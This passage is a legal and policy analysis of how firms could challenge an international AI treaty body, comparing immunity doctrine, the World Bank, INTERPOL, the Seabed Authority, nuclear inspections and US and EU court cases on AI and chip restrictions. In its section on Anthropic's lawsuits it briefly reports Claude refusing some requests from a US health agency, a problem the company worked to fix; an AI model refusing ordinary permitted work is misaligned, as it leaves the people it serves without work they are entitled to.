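- an act in the United States connected with commercial activity elsewhere
- an act abroad, connected with commercial activity abroad, that has a direct effect in the United States.

The Indian plaintiffs still lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021). The judges decided that the core of the lawsuit was the way the plant operated in India. The IFC had made its decisions in Washington, but those decisions would have harmed nobody without the plant. The judges relied on an earlier case in which a woman was injured at an Austrian train station. Buying her rail pass in the United States did not let her sue the Austrian railway in American courts.

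An American developer could more easily show a connection to the United States, since the body would be stopping a training run in, say, Texas. It would have more trouble showing that the refusal was commercial. American courts look at the kind of act and largely ignore its purpose, and they treat an organisation as commercial when it acts like a private player in a market. Regulators grant and refuse permission, so the commercial exception would probably not apply, however much money the developer lost. It might apply if the body rented out seized chips or bought computing power for its own tests. A separate exception covers some damage to property in the United States, but it excludes discretionary decisions, and a refusal would almost certainly be one.

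A treaty could also give the AI body immunity that *Jam* does not limit. A note in the American Journal of International Law, *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), points out that the IFC's immunity in the case depended only on the 1945 Act. According to Freshfields' *Supreme Court limits immunity of international organizations* (2019), the ruling does not affect immunity that comes from an organisation's own charter, so the UN and the International Monetary Fund may remain largely immune.

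### The International Court of Justice

Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, so a company cannot sue there, and nobody can sue an international organisation there. UN bodies and some agencies can ask the court for an advisory opinion, but these opinions are not normally binding, and a developer that has been refused permission cannot request one.

The court also has no general power to review Security Council decisions. It said so in a 1971 opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia, although it went on to consider the objections to the UN resolutions in that case. Libya later came closest to making the court rule on a Council decision, after the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killed 270 people.

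The United States and Britain wanted Libya to hand over two suspects. On 3 March 1992 Libya sued both countries under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on attacks against aircraft that lets a state prosecute suspects itself instead of extraditing them. It asked the court for an urgent order to protect that right. On 31 March, three days after the hearings ended, the Security Council adopted resolution 748, which required Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. Two weeks later the court refused the urgent order by 11 votes to 5. It reasoned that Libya had to obey the resolution under Article 25 of the UN Charter, and that Article 103 appeared to put this duty ahead of the Montreal Convention.

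In 1998 the court held that it could hear the case, because Libya had filed it before the Council adopted any binding resolution. It left for later whether the resolutions had made Libya's claims pointless. Libya had handed over the suspects by 1999, and the parties ended the case in 2003 before the court decided that question. The court had refused to treat a Council resolution as an automatic bar to a lawsuit, but in eleven years it had not said whether it could find one invalid.

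Article 103 would not cover an AI treaty outside the UN, so the court might examine the treaty body's decisions more freely if two states brought a dispute about them. But both states have to accept the court's jurisdiction, and the United States and China, which would run the council in the MIRI draft, do not accept it in general. If China's inspector refused a Brazilian company's run, Brazil could sue China only if the AI treaty or a special agreement allowed it.

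### What a treaty could say instead

The simplest fix would be for the treaty to waive the body's immunity for certain decisions in advance. The waiver would have to be very explicit. The IFC's founding articles mention lawsuits against it, but the D.C. Circuit held that they did not waive immunity for the Gujarat case (Justia, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, 2017). A broad waiver would also let courts in many countries decide which training runs go ahead, which is the problem immunity is meant to solve. Naming a single court would avoid this, if the members could agree on one.

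The space agency's rules contain a weaker version, under which its council must waive immunity whenever relying on it would "impede the course of justice" and a waiver would not harm the agency's interests. But the council decides whether these conditions hold, and it refused to waive immunity for Waite and Kennedy. An AI body would have an even stronger reason to find that a lawsuit would harm its interests.

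A limited exception to immunity would be easier for states to accept. The treaty could keep immunity for decisions about training and chips but send contract disputes to arbitration, as the space agency does. It could also send claims for physical damage during inspections to arbitration. The agency's rules let member states take damage claims to an international tribunal, and an AI treaty could extend that right to the owner of the damaged machines. Drafters should also make the exception binding on any successor, because states could easily start with a temporary AI body and replace it within a few years. An earlier space organisation had agreed that German courts could hear some staff disputes, but the lower German courts held that its replacement was a new organisation and not bound by that agreement.

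An internal forum would matter most to the refused developer. The space agency's Appeals Board can cancel a decision, order the agency to repair the damage and rule on its own jurisdiction. If the agency shows that cancelling a decision would cause major difficulties, the board may award compensation instead. That rule could suit AI particularly well, because a reviewer could find that the body had wrongly refused a run and award the developer compensation for its losses, without allowing the run if it had since come to look dangerous. A forum like this would also help the body meet the *Waite and Kennedy* test.

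*Georges* suggests that the treaty could make the promise of a forum enforceable by making the body's immunity conditional on a working forum and expressly letting companies rely on that condition in court. But a government that wanted to expose the body to lawsuits could then block the appointment of the forum's members, much as disagreement among the Security Council's permanent members has held up the new Focal Point. To prevent this, the treaty would need to keep existing members in office until they were replaced.

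## How do other international bodies let companies and individuals challenge them?

Some international organisations have forums for outsiders, though the European Space Agency's Appeals Board mainly hears disputes with staff. The World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects, has a Sanctions Board where firms can contest the Bank's accusations of fraud or corruption. INTERPOL, which passes information between national police forces, has a Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files that can delete data about a wanted person. Companies that want to mine the deep seabed can sue their international regulator in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a court created by the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

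| | World Bank | INTERPOL | Deep seabed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain? | A firm or person whom the Bank accuses of misconduct | People who think INTERPOL holds data about them | States, mining contractors and some applicants for contracts |
| Who decides? | Seven outsiders on the Sanctions Board | Five lawyers whom member states elect | Judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea |
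| Does the result bind the organisation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the measure stay in force meanwhile? | Yes, if the proposed ban exceeds six months | Yes, unless the Commission orders otherwise | Penalties wait, but emergency orders do not |
| How long does a case take? | About ten months from the appeal | Up to nine months on paper, often longer | No company has tested it |
| How many cases are there? | About six decisions a year | 2,586 new requests in 2024 | One advisory opinion, in 2011 |

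### Debarment at the World Bank

Debarment is probably the closest existing match to putting an AI company on a list. The Bank names a firm and bars it from contracts that the Bank finances. The World Bank's *Sanctions Proceedings and Settlements in Bank Financed Projects* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. The Bank's investigators send their accusations to its Suspension and Debarment Officer. They must include any evidence they have that helps the firm.
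2. If the officer finds enough evidence that the firm probably committed the misconduct, he or she sends it a notice with a recommended sanction. If that sanction is debarment for more than six months, the firm is suspended from new contracts immediately.
3. The firm has 30 days to send the officer a written explanation. The officer then has 30 days to withdraw the notice, reduce the sanction or lift the suspension.
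4. The firm has 90 days from the notice to take its case to the Sanctions Board. If it does nothing, the recommended sanction takes effect.
5. The Board decides whether the misconduct probably happened and chooses the sanction itself. Either side can ask for a hearing.

According to the World Bank, the Board's members all come from outside the World Bank Group and review each case "without any deference" to the officer's findings. This is merits review, and the Board's decision is final. But a firm cannot demand documents from the Bank or cross-examine witnesses, and the Board may choose a heavier sanction than the officer did.

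Asking the officer to reconsider rarely ends a case. According to the World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion*, the officer received 195 explanations between July 2006 and June 2025. The officer withdrew the notice in response to four of them and recommended a lighter sanction in response to another 40. A developer could expect similar odds if its only appeal went to the official who had refused its training run.

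In the same period the Bank sanctioned 850 firms and people. Half of them did not contest the officer's recommendation, 263 settled, and the Board sanctioned the remaining 162. Those who settled or did not contest may still have had a defence. Some firms with a reasonable one probably settle because they usually remain suspended while they appeal. A firm may need up to three months to file its appeal and then waits about ten months for a decision, or eleven if there is a hearing. Several debarments in the year to June 2025 had minimum terms of only 15 or 18 months, so a firm that fought such a case could be excluded for nearly as long as one that accepted the sanction. The Board takes time under suspension into account when it sets a sanction, but this doesn't help a firm that it clears.

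The Board sometimes rejects the Bank's case. In the year to June 2025, it cleared two firms and one individual and imposed no sanctions. All 28 of the Bank's own debarments that year came from settlements or uncontested cases. Three acquittals are too few to show how often the investigators are wrong.

The Bank can also suspend a firm before the investigation ends, and its rules for doing so would suit an order to pause a training run. The investigators must already have sufficient evidence and expect to file their accusations within a year. The officer must think that the misconduct would justify at least two years' debarment. The suspension lasts six months, can be extended by up to six more, and ends automatically if the investigators have not filed by then. By contrast, a pause under the MIRI draft would last until the technical body considered it safe to continue.

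The investigators can ask to withhold evidence, for example because it would endanger a witness, but they must show that the firm could still respond meaningfully without it. When a firm appeals, the Board reviews the request afresh. If the Board refuses, the investigators can drop the case or the evidence, remove sensitive details, or let the firm read the document in a Bank office without copying it. An AI body could let firms read test results in the same way. But it would need a further ground for secrecy, because the Bank's grounds mostly protect people or keep promises, and some AI test results might be dangerous in themselves.

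Debarment restricts a firm much less than an AI restriction could. The World Bank controls only its own money, so a debarred construction company can still build roads for other clients. A developer whose training run is illegal in every member state would have no comparable alternative. The World Bank says other development banks enforce its debarments of more than a year, and it enforces theirs. In the year to June 2025, it began enforcing other banks' debarments of 20 firms and people, including the Ecuadorian company Telconet, which was debarred for eleven years. Telconet can still sell its services to customers who don't need a development bank's money.

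This difference may also explain why the Bank could accept a binding review. If the Board wrongly clears a firm, the Bank risks losing some money to a bad contractor. Governments would be much more reluctant to let outsiders make the final decision about a model they thought dangerous.

### Police files at INTERPOL

INTERPOL issues red notices, which ask police around the world to find a person and provisionally arrest them for extradition. Its rules forbid political cases, but some governments have used notices against political opponents. A person named in a notice can ask the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files to delete the data.

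Governments often want the information behind an INTERPOL notice kept secret, as they probably would with intelligence about hidden chips. The Commission's Statute (INTERPOL 2016, amended November 2025) gives the Commission unlimited access to INTERPOL's information system. But a national police force may keep its strongest evidence out of that system, and the Commission then has to ask for it. The UN Ombudsperson has no right of access like the Commission's and depends on agreements with governments.

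A government that ignores the Commission risks losing the case. *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara* (2025) reports that in 2024 the Commission found about 60 percent of the data in deletion cases in breach of INTERPOL's rules, including some cases in which the country that supplied the data had not cooperated at all. In the harder cases, which the members decide together at their sessions, 65 percent of the data complied. So the overall breach rate is higher than it would be if every government defended its data. The share of data that complies rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024 as governments became better at replying, according to Bromund's *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL's CCF*.

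Either side can ask the Commission to withhold information from the other, and governments do so much more often than applicants. McHenry, who chairs the Commission, said these requests slow cases and the parties do not always give enough information to justify them. She planned to explain more clearly what a request must contain.

The Commission has access to files and checks whether data complies with INTERPOL's rules, but it cannot decide whether an applicant is guilty or whether either side's factual claims are true. A reviewer with the same limits could check whether an inspector had authority to make a finding, but it could not recount the operations in a training run, so it would be little use to a developer who says the inspector miscounted them.

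Delay is the most common complaint. New admissible requests rose from 975 in 2017 to 2,586 in 2024, when 45 percent asked for deletion and 37 percent for access to data, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF Annual Activity Report for 2024* (2026). The Statute sets a limit of four months for access requests and nine for deletion requests, with extensions when circumstances justify them. The European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA, 2026) says that the Commission misses these limits very frequently. Filing a request does not suspend a red notice, so an applicant may have to avoid travelling until the Commission decides.

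The delays arose mostly because the Commission had too few staff and another part of INTERPOL was slow to tell it whether the organisation held data on an applicant. The Commission closed 2,717 cases in 2024, more than it received, but McHenry expected the delays to be worse in 2025. By then, member states had voted for more money. An AI body would start with far fewer affected parties, but a change to a widely used definition could produce a rush of complaints, so the reviewer would need enough technical staff to handle it.

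INTERPOL's member states elect the Commission, which raises doubts about its independence. In December 2026 they chose Padmini Singh, director of prosecution at India's Central Bureau of Investigation, by 83 of 131 votes, according to DT Next's *India's Padmini Singh elected to key Interpol oversight panel*. The same bureau handles India's dealings with INTERPOL. Commission members serve in a personal capacity. The Commission's operating rules, which it adopted in March 2017 and last amended in March 2026, require members to withdraw from cases where the data came from their own country, according to INTERPOL (2017).

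The Commission's decisions cannot be appealed. An applicant can ask it to revise a decision if significant new facts emerge, but Red Notice Monitor calls the hurdles "formidable".

INTERPOL has a strong reason of its own to keep the Commission working. It has told its members that it relies on the Commission's ability to provide an effective remedy when it defends its immunity in national courts. EJIL: Talk!'s *Echoes of Kadi* connects INTERPOL's reforms with the *Waite and Kennedy* test and with Kadi's case. If the delays became bad enough, a judge might decide that the remedy was not effective in practice.

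### Mining contractors and the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining in the seabed beyond national waters. To mine there, a private company needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the Authority. Article 187 of the Law of the Sea Convention lets contractors take the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. A sponsored applicant that has met the formal conditions can also sue if the Authority refuses it a contract. This is the nearest existing equivalent to challenging a refusal to allow an AI training run.

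Article 189 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bars the judges of the Seabed Disputes Chamber from substituting their own discretion for the International Seabed Authority's or striking down its general rules. They can decide whether the Authority exceeded its jurisdiction, misused its power, or applied a rule to one company in a way that breaches the contract or the Convention. They can also award damages.

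If an AI treaty copied both articles, a developer could not ask the court to raise a cap of 10^24 FLOP or to find that its planned model would be safe. It could argue that the body had blocked the training run to help a competitor, which would be a misuse of power, or that the body had counted operations that the treaty excludes. Judges could therefore handle most of the disputes that Article 189 leaves to them, but a developer would have no remedy against a prediction that was lawful but mistaken.

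Annex III of the Convention also bars the Authority from carrying out a fine, suspension or termination until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to use its legal remedies. Emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment still take effect at once. An AI treaty could likewise delay penalties while letting emergency pauses take effect immediately. Such a delay would not help a new applicant, because suspending a refusal does not give anybody permission to start.

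Nobody knows how well the Seabed Disputes Chamber would work for a company. Through 2024, its only ruling was a 2011 advisory opinion on the duties of sponsoring states, which took less than nine months. No contractor had sued. The International Seabed Authority had approved exploration but no commercial mining, so there was less to dispute, and contractors may not want to antagonise a regulator whose permission they will need later.

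A company can also try to avoid the Authority. In April 2025 a subsidiary of The Metals Company asked the United States, which has not joined the Convention, for permission under American law to mine the international seabed. An AI developer could similarly turn to a country that had enough chips and stayed outside an AI treaty.

### Carbon credits

The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism let projects in developing countries earn credits for reducing emissions. A ten-member executive board decided which projects could register, and it registered more than 7,800. Each project had to show that it would not have gone ahead without the income from credits. The board therefore had to judge a prediction about a situation nobody could observe, and an AI body would have to do the same if it refused to let a developer train a model.

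Developers whose projects were refused could revise them and try again, but they could not appeal. At the Cancún climate conference in 2010, governments asked negotiators to recommend an appeals procedure. The negotiators disagreed about whether it should cover only refusals or approvals too. A procedure limited to refusals would mainly have helped project developers, since people living near a proposed dam, for example, would need to appeal its approval. Governments never adopted either version.

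The Article 6.4 mechanism, the Paris Agreement's replacement for the Clean Development Mechanism, included a way to challenge decisions from the start. The rules that governments adopted in Glasgow in 2021 allow stakeholders, project participants and participating states to appeal decisions or take a grievance to an independent process. The mechanism's Supervisory Body adopted the detailed procedure in May 2024, before the mechanism had issued any credits, so the procedure had no record of use at that point.

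The timing probably mattered, because once the older board was making decisions, negotiators could see which projects and countries an appeal would help. It may be easier to agree on a procedure before anyone knows who will need it. The Paris rules also show that states can accept challenges from people who object to an approval, an issue that has rarely come up in sanctions law.

### Nuclear and chemical inspections

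The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose treaty the MIRI draft borrows from, give companies no standing to challenge their decisions. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state can bring a question to the agency's Board of Governors and take most disputes to arbitration. But the state cannot arbitrate the Board's finding that inspectors are unable to rule out a diversion of nuclear material, which has the most serious consequences of any finding.

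There are two good reasons for leaving companies out. First, the treaties place duties on states, which then regulate companies through national law. Second, a power company that loses its reactor licence can normally challenge its national regulator in a national court.

The inspections also have built-in protections. IAEA inspectors must keep disruption to a minimum and protect commercial secrets, and a state can object to a particular inspector. Under managed access, the state and the inspectors agree on limits that protect sensitive information but still let the inspectors make the checks they came to make. At a chemical plant, this can mean covering equipment, removing papers or logging off computers. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a short-notice challenge inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous or abusive.

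These protections are incomplete, because the Chemical Weapons Convention says that the OPCW is not liable if its staff leak confidential information. A 1998 American statute fills part of the gap. It requires officials to get a warrant if a plant's owner refuses an inspection, and it lets the owner sue the United States for property that international inspectors take or damage. Unlike the OPCW, the United States has no immunity from these claims.

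### When private firms own the asset

The nuclear and chemical model could work for AI chips even though private companies own most of them. Private firms also own most of the industrial plants that the OPCW inspects, and the firms' lack of standing has caused little visible trouble.

Whether companies can challenge an international body seems to depend more on what the body decides than on who owns the asset. The OPCW does not license ordinary chemical plants, and the IAEA does not license reactors. A company may lose a few days' work and perhaps a trade secret through a bad inspection. The Seabed Authority and the carbon board decided whether private projects could go ahead. Governments gave companies a right to sue the Seabed Authority, and they spent years discussing an appeals process for the carbon board. An AI body that only checked declared data centres could reasonably follow the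 IAEA, but one that approved training runs would be much closer to the Seabed Authority.

Managed access would also protect AI companies less well than chemical companies. The owner of a chemical plant can put away its customer list, because an inspector looking for a banned chemical does not need to see it. But an inspector checking a training run may need the code and the data, which are often the developer's most valuable secrets.

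Relying on states is also harder when several companies have a stake in the same machines. An American firm might own a cluster in Malaysia and rent it to an Indian developer. If the body ordered the cluster to shut down, Malaysia would have to enforce the order, but the developer would lose its training run. Malaysia might see little reason to start a dispute on the developer's behalf. A law like the American one could let the developer claim compensation from Malaysia, but it would not restart the run.

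## How do courts review security restrictions on AI and chip companies?

The Indian developer renting chips in Malaysia would lose its training run because the Malaysian government enforced the body's order, so the developer would probably go to a Malaysian court first. Nobody knows how national judges would treat an order from an AI treaty, but American judges decided five disputes over comparable national restrictions in August and September 2026 alone. The company won at least part of its case in four of them. Only two of those wins lifted a restriction, and one of those two companies remained under a second restriction that another court upheld.

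### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, had an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

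In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It filed both cases on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures within three weeks and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In her opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), she explained that the government's whole case rested on a four-page memo, which an official had written after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. The official's main concern was that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation.

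Anthropic first saw this reasoning after it had sued. It then gave the court statements from two executives, who explained that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before they use it. The government offered no evidence against this and dropped the claim. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

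Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but she still found the designation unlawful on several grounds:

- The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms, which is not sabotage.
- Hegseth had to decide that less intrusive measures would not work. He said so, but nothing in the government's files showed that anybody had considered any.
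- The department's rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. The assessment came from the official who was negotiating with Anthropic.
- Nothing was so urgent that the government could skip giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond.
- The measures punished Anthropic for public criticism, which the First Amendment protects.

The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Its negotiator further weakened its case by emailing Anthropic, the morning after the date on the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

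The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while the case continued. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they weighed this against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during an armed conflict, and called Anthropic's harm "relatively contained". They agreed, however, to hear the case quickly.

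On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic, whatever its motive, manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks.

| | California | Washington |
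|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Why did the government exclude Anthropic? | To punish its criticism | Because it refused an essential contract term |
| Did the court suspend the measure early on? | Yes, on 26 March | No, on 8 April |
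| Who won? | Mostly Anthropic, on 27 August | The government, on 25 September |

The statutes explain much of this, but the judges also interpreted similar facts differently. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave this little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the Washington majority did rely on past refusals, even though Anthropic had since resolved them.

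The judges also disagreed about what follows from nobody fully understanding how AI models work. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin thought this could not justify singling out Anthropic, since every advanced model is a black box. Lin's argument is the better one when a government restricts one company and keeps using its competitors' models, but it would be weaker against a treaty body that restricted all large models for the same reason.

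The third Washington judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds limits into its product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November.

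In the meantime, Lin's permanent injunction stops agencies from carrying out the measures she struck down. But the second designation still keeps Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors' defence work, so the government needed to win only one of the two cases to exclude it.

These cases suggest that how much a court can review will depend heavily on the wording of the national law that carries out an AI treaty. If an American statute let an agency stop any training run that the international body had refused, a judge could check little more than whether the body had refused it. If the statute also required the agency to find a specific danger and consider milder measures, the developer could contest both findings, as Anthropic did in California. The United States might then lose in its own courts and breach the treaty as a result.

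### Export controls and the Entity List

The US Entity List, which the Commerce Department publishes under the Export Administration Regulations, is probably the closest national equivalent to the chip controls in the treaty drafts. Anyone sending a listed company American goods or technology covered by its listing needs a licence, which the department often refuses. The list includes Huawei, the Chinese chip maker SMIC and the Chinese AI developers SenseTime and Zhipu.

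Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on the list. They must have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company threatens American security or foreign policy. The company usually learns of the decision when the government publishes it.

A listed company can ask the committee in writing to remove it, but removal needs a unanimous vote, while adding a company takes only a majority. One department can therefore keep a company on the list, much as one government could keep a name on the UN's al-Qaida list before 2011. A department that disagrees with a vote can take the matter to more senior officials, but the company cannot appeal a refusal within the Commerce Department.

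A company can do little in court to contest American export controls. Most challenges to American agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down decisions that are arbitrary or lack evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from this review. A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but both are hard to prove.

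A Chinese subsidiary of the Hong Kong clothing maker Esquel made the second argument. The U.S. government had listed it in 2020 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, which the company denied. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing because Esquel probably could not show that the Commerce Department had crossed a clear legal limit, a question that depended little on whether the allegation was true.

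Companies that want relief often negotiate. The United States put Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, on the Entity List in February 2024 and removed it eight months later, after the company had begun to leave dozens of countries where governments might misuse its products. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The rule led to a $4.5 billion charge, but Nvidia lobbied the administration instead of suing, and in July it said that officials had promised to grant licences. Negotiating is far easier for a large company with political connections than for a small foreign buyer of chips.

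Export controls can also restrict AI models. In June 2026 a US export-control measure led Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the measure was issued under the 2018 Act, Anthropic could not have sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the basis for several of its winning claims in California. It would have had to argue that the measure was unconstitutional or clearly breached the statute.

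A government that joined an AI treaty might well enforce the treaty's chip rules through export controls, because that system already exists. If the United States did this, American companies would have much less protection than under a new statute with ordinary judicial review. Foreign buyers would have even less, since those with no presence in the United States may have no constitutional rights there.

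### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Judges have more room to review the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, because the Administrative Procedure Act does apply to it. In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on an older version of the list, and an executive order would soon have stopped Americans from investing in the company. Xiaomi sued, and in March, early in the case, Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the listing. He found that the Pentagon's main evidence, Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder, Lei Jun, did not show that the company was controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military. The Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi that May.

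Congress had meanwhile created a new list, the Section 1260H list, with wider criteria. It covers companies that contribute to China's defence industry and knowingly receive government help through certain military-linked science programmes, without requiring proof that the military controls them. The legal consequences of being listed have also grown. For example, the Pentagon has not been allowed to buy from listed companies since 30 June 2026.

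The drone maker DJI and Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, lost their first cases against the new list in 2025. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit partly reversed those rulings in two opinions by the same judge.

DJI's case shows how much the wider criteria help the government. A Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as a national technology centre, and a news article said that such centres enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. DJI said it had never received any help through this status. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the court held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer from the article that DJI had received such help. Judges require only enough evidence to satisfy a reasonable mind, and Judge Bradley Garcia noted in the court's opinion that this threshold "is not high".

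But the Pentagon also had to show that DJI contributed to China's defence industry. It had blacked out its entire explanation for this finding in the public version of its report. The trial judge had upheld the finding without reading the classified version, relying instead on the government's court filings and other parts of the report. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back because a court must judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time.

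The two companies also argued that the Pentagon should have warned them before listing them, and only Hesai won on this point. American law requires a hearing if the government damages a company's reputation and also either takes away a legal right or largely shuts the company out of its trade. DJI argued that it had been largely shut out of its trade, but it lost because it still sold about 90 percent of the world's consumer drones. Hesai argued that it had lost the right to compete for government contracts, and the court agreed. DJI had lost the same right but did not argue this on appeal.

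Garcia's opinion in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) requires the Pentagon to show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, at least in writing, before finalizing its listing. The government argued that companies would use the warning to hide their ties to China. The court wanted specific reasons to expect this from Hesai, which was publicly traded and already knew of the Pentagon's interest. Hesai also did not have to prove that its answers would have changed the decision.

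This ruling would help an AI developer that an American agency wanted to put on a public list, but it might not help one that had applied for permission to train a model. Under American law, an applicant often has no protected right to a permit if officials have wide discretion to refuse it, and a confidential refusal may not damage the applicant's reputation. The statute would therefore need to give applicants a right to be heard.

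The D.C. Circuit's ruling in Anthropic's case a month later seems to conflict with *Hesai*, since it accepted notice given after the government acted, possibly because Hegseth had formally found an "urgent national security interest" in acting at once. If judges accept such findings easily, an AI agency could avoid most early hearings by declaring its decisions urgent.

Both companies remained on the list. Hesai's designation is still in effect because the court told the Pentagon to repair its procedure without cancelling the listing, as Clough (2026) reported in *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says*. The Pentagon had also published a new annual list in June 2026 that named both companies again. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* points out that even a final victory over the 2025 listing would not affect the new one, which rests on other reasons.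 An AI body that reissued its restrictions every few months could similarly keep them in force despite losing in court, unless the court could review the latest version within the same case.

The Chinese drug-research company WuXi AppTec did better. In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the listing to a scarlet letter that tells others to keep away. On 7 August he barred the Pentagon from giving effect to the listing while the case continues, according to *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展* (肖, 2026). So the new criteria do not make every challenge hopeless.

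The Xiaomi and DJI cases seem to have ended differently mostly because the statutory tests differed. Xiaomi's case concerned military control, and an honour from the Chinese state was weak evidence of that. DJI's concerned government help, for which official recognition that brought subsidies was much stronger evidence. Xiaomi also asked for urgent relief before the investment ban took effect, while DJI sued two years after its first listing, when its continued success made serious harm harder to show.

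### Fines and restrictions under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act provides for judicial review. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines apply to providers that intentionally or negligently break the rules, withhold documents, refuse access to a model for evaluation or ignore a request to take certain measures. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond.

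The Court of Justice then has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, which means it can cancel, reduce or increase it based on the judges' own view of the right amount. The EU's courts have long had this power in competition law. In 2022, four years after the Commission's decision, the General Court cut Google's fine over its Android system from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion.

EU courts do not seem to have reviewed any Commission fines under the AI Act yet. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose AI models until 2 August 2026, and no fine appears to have been made public.

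Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw it from the market. Developers may care more about this power because a restriction could easily cost them more than a fine. Unlimited jurisdiction covers only the fine, so a restriction would get a narrower review. If a provider challenged a withdrawal, the judges would normally ask whether the Commission had acted lawfully, and they usually give it considerable room on complex technical questions.

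A lawsuit would not suspend the withdrawal either. The provider would have to ask the court for a suspension and show that its case was serious, the matter was urgent and its interests outweighed the public's. Judges in Luxembourg rarely treat financial loss alone as urgent unless it threatens the company's survival. A wealthy AI company might find that test very hard to meet.

### Evidence the company cannot see

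An agency that restricts AI may need to keep secret its dangerous test results or its intelligence about hidden chips. Judges in the US, Britain and the EU can use some evidence that the challenger has not seen, but each system protects the challenger differently.

In the United States, a judge may read classified files without showing them to the company, and the law behind the Section 1260H list expressly allows this. The trial judge in DJI's case can now read the full report and will decide whether DJI's lawyers may see any of it. Hesai won a right to advance notice, but only of unclassified evidence. A company can therefore respond to the evidence the government chose not to classify, but in DJI's case all the evidence on one of the two main findings was classified.

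Some American judges have wanted the government to share more of its evidence. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the government should have considered giving a charity an unclassified summary of the evidence, or letting a lawyer with security clearance see it. But companies cannot count on either option in every American court.

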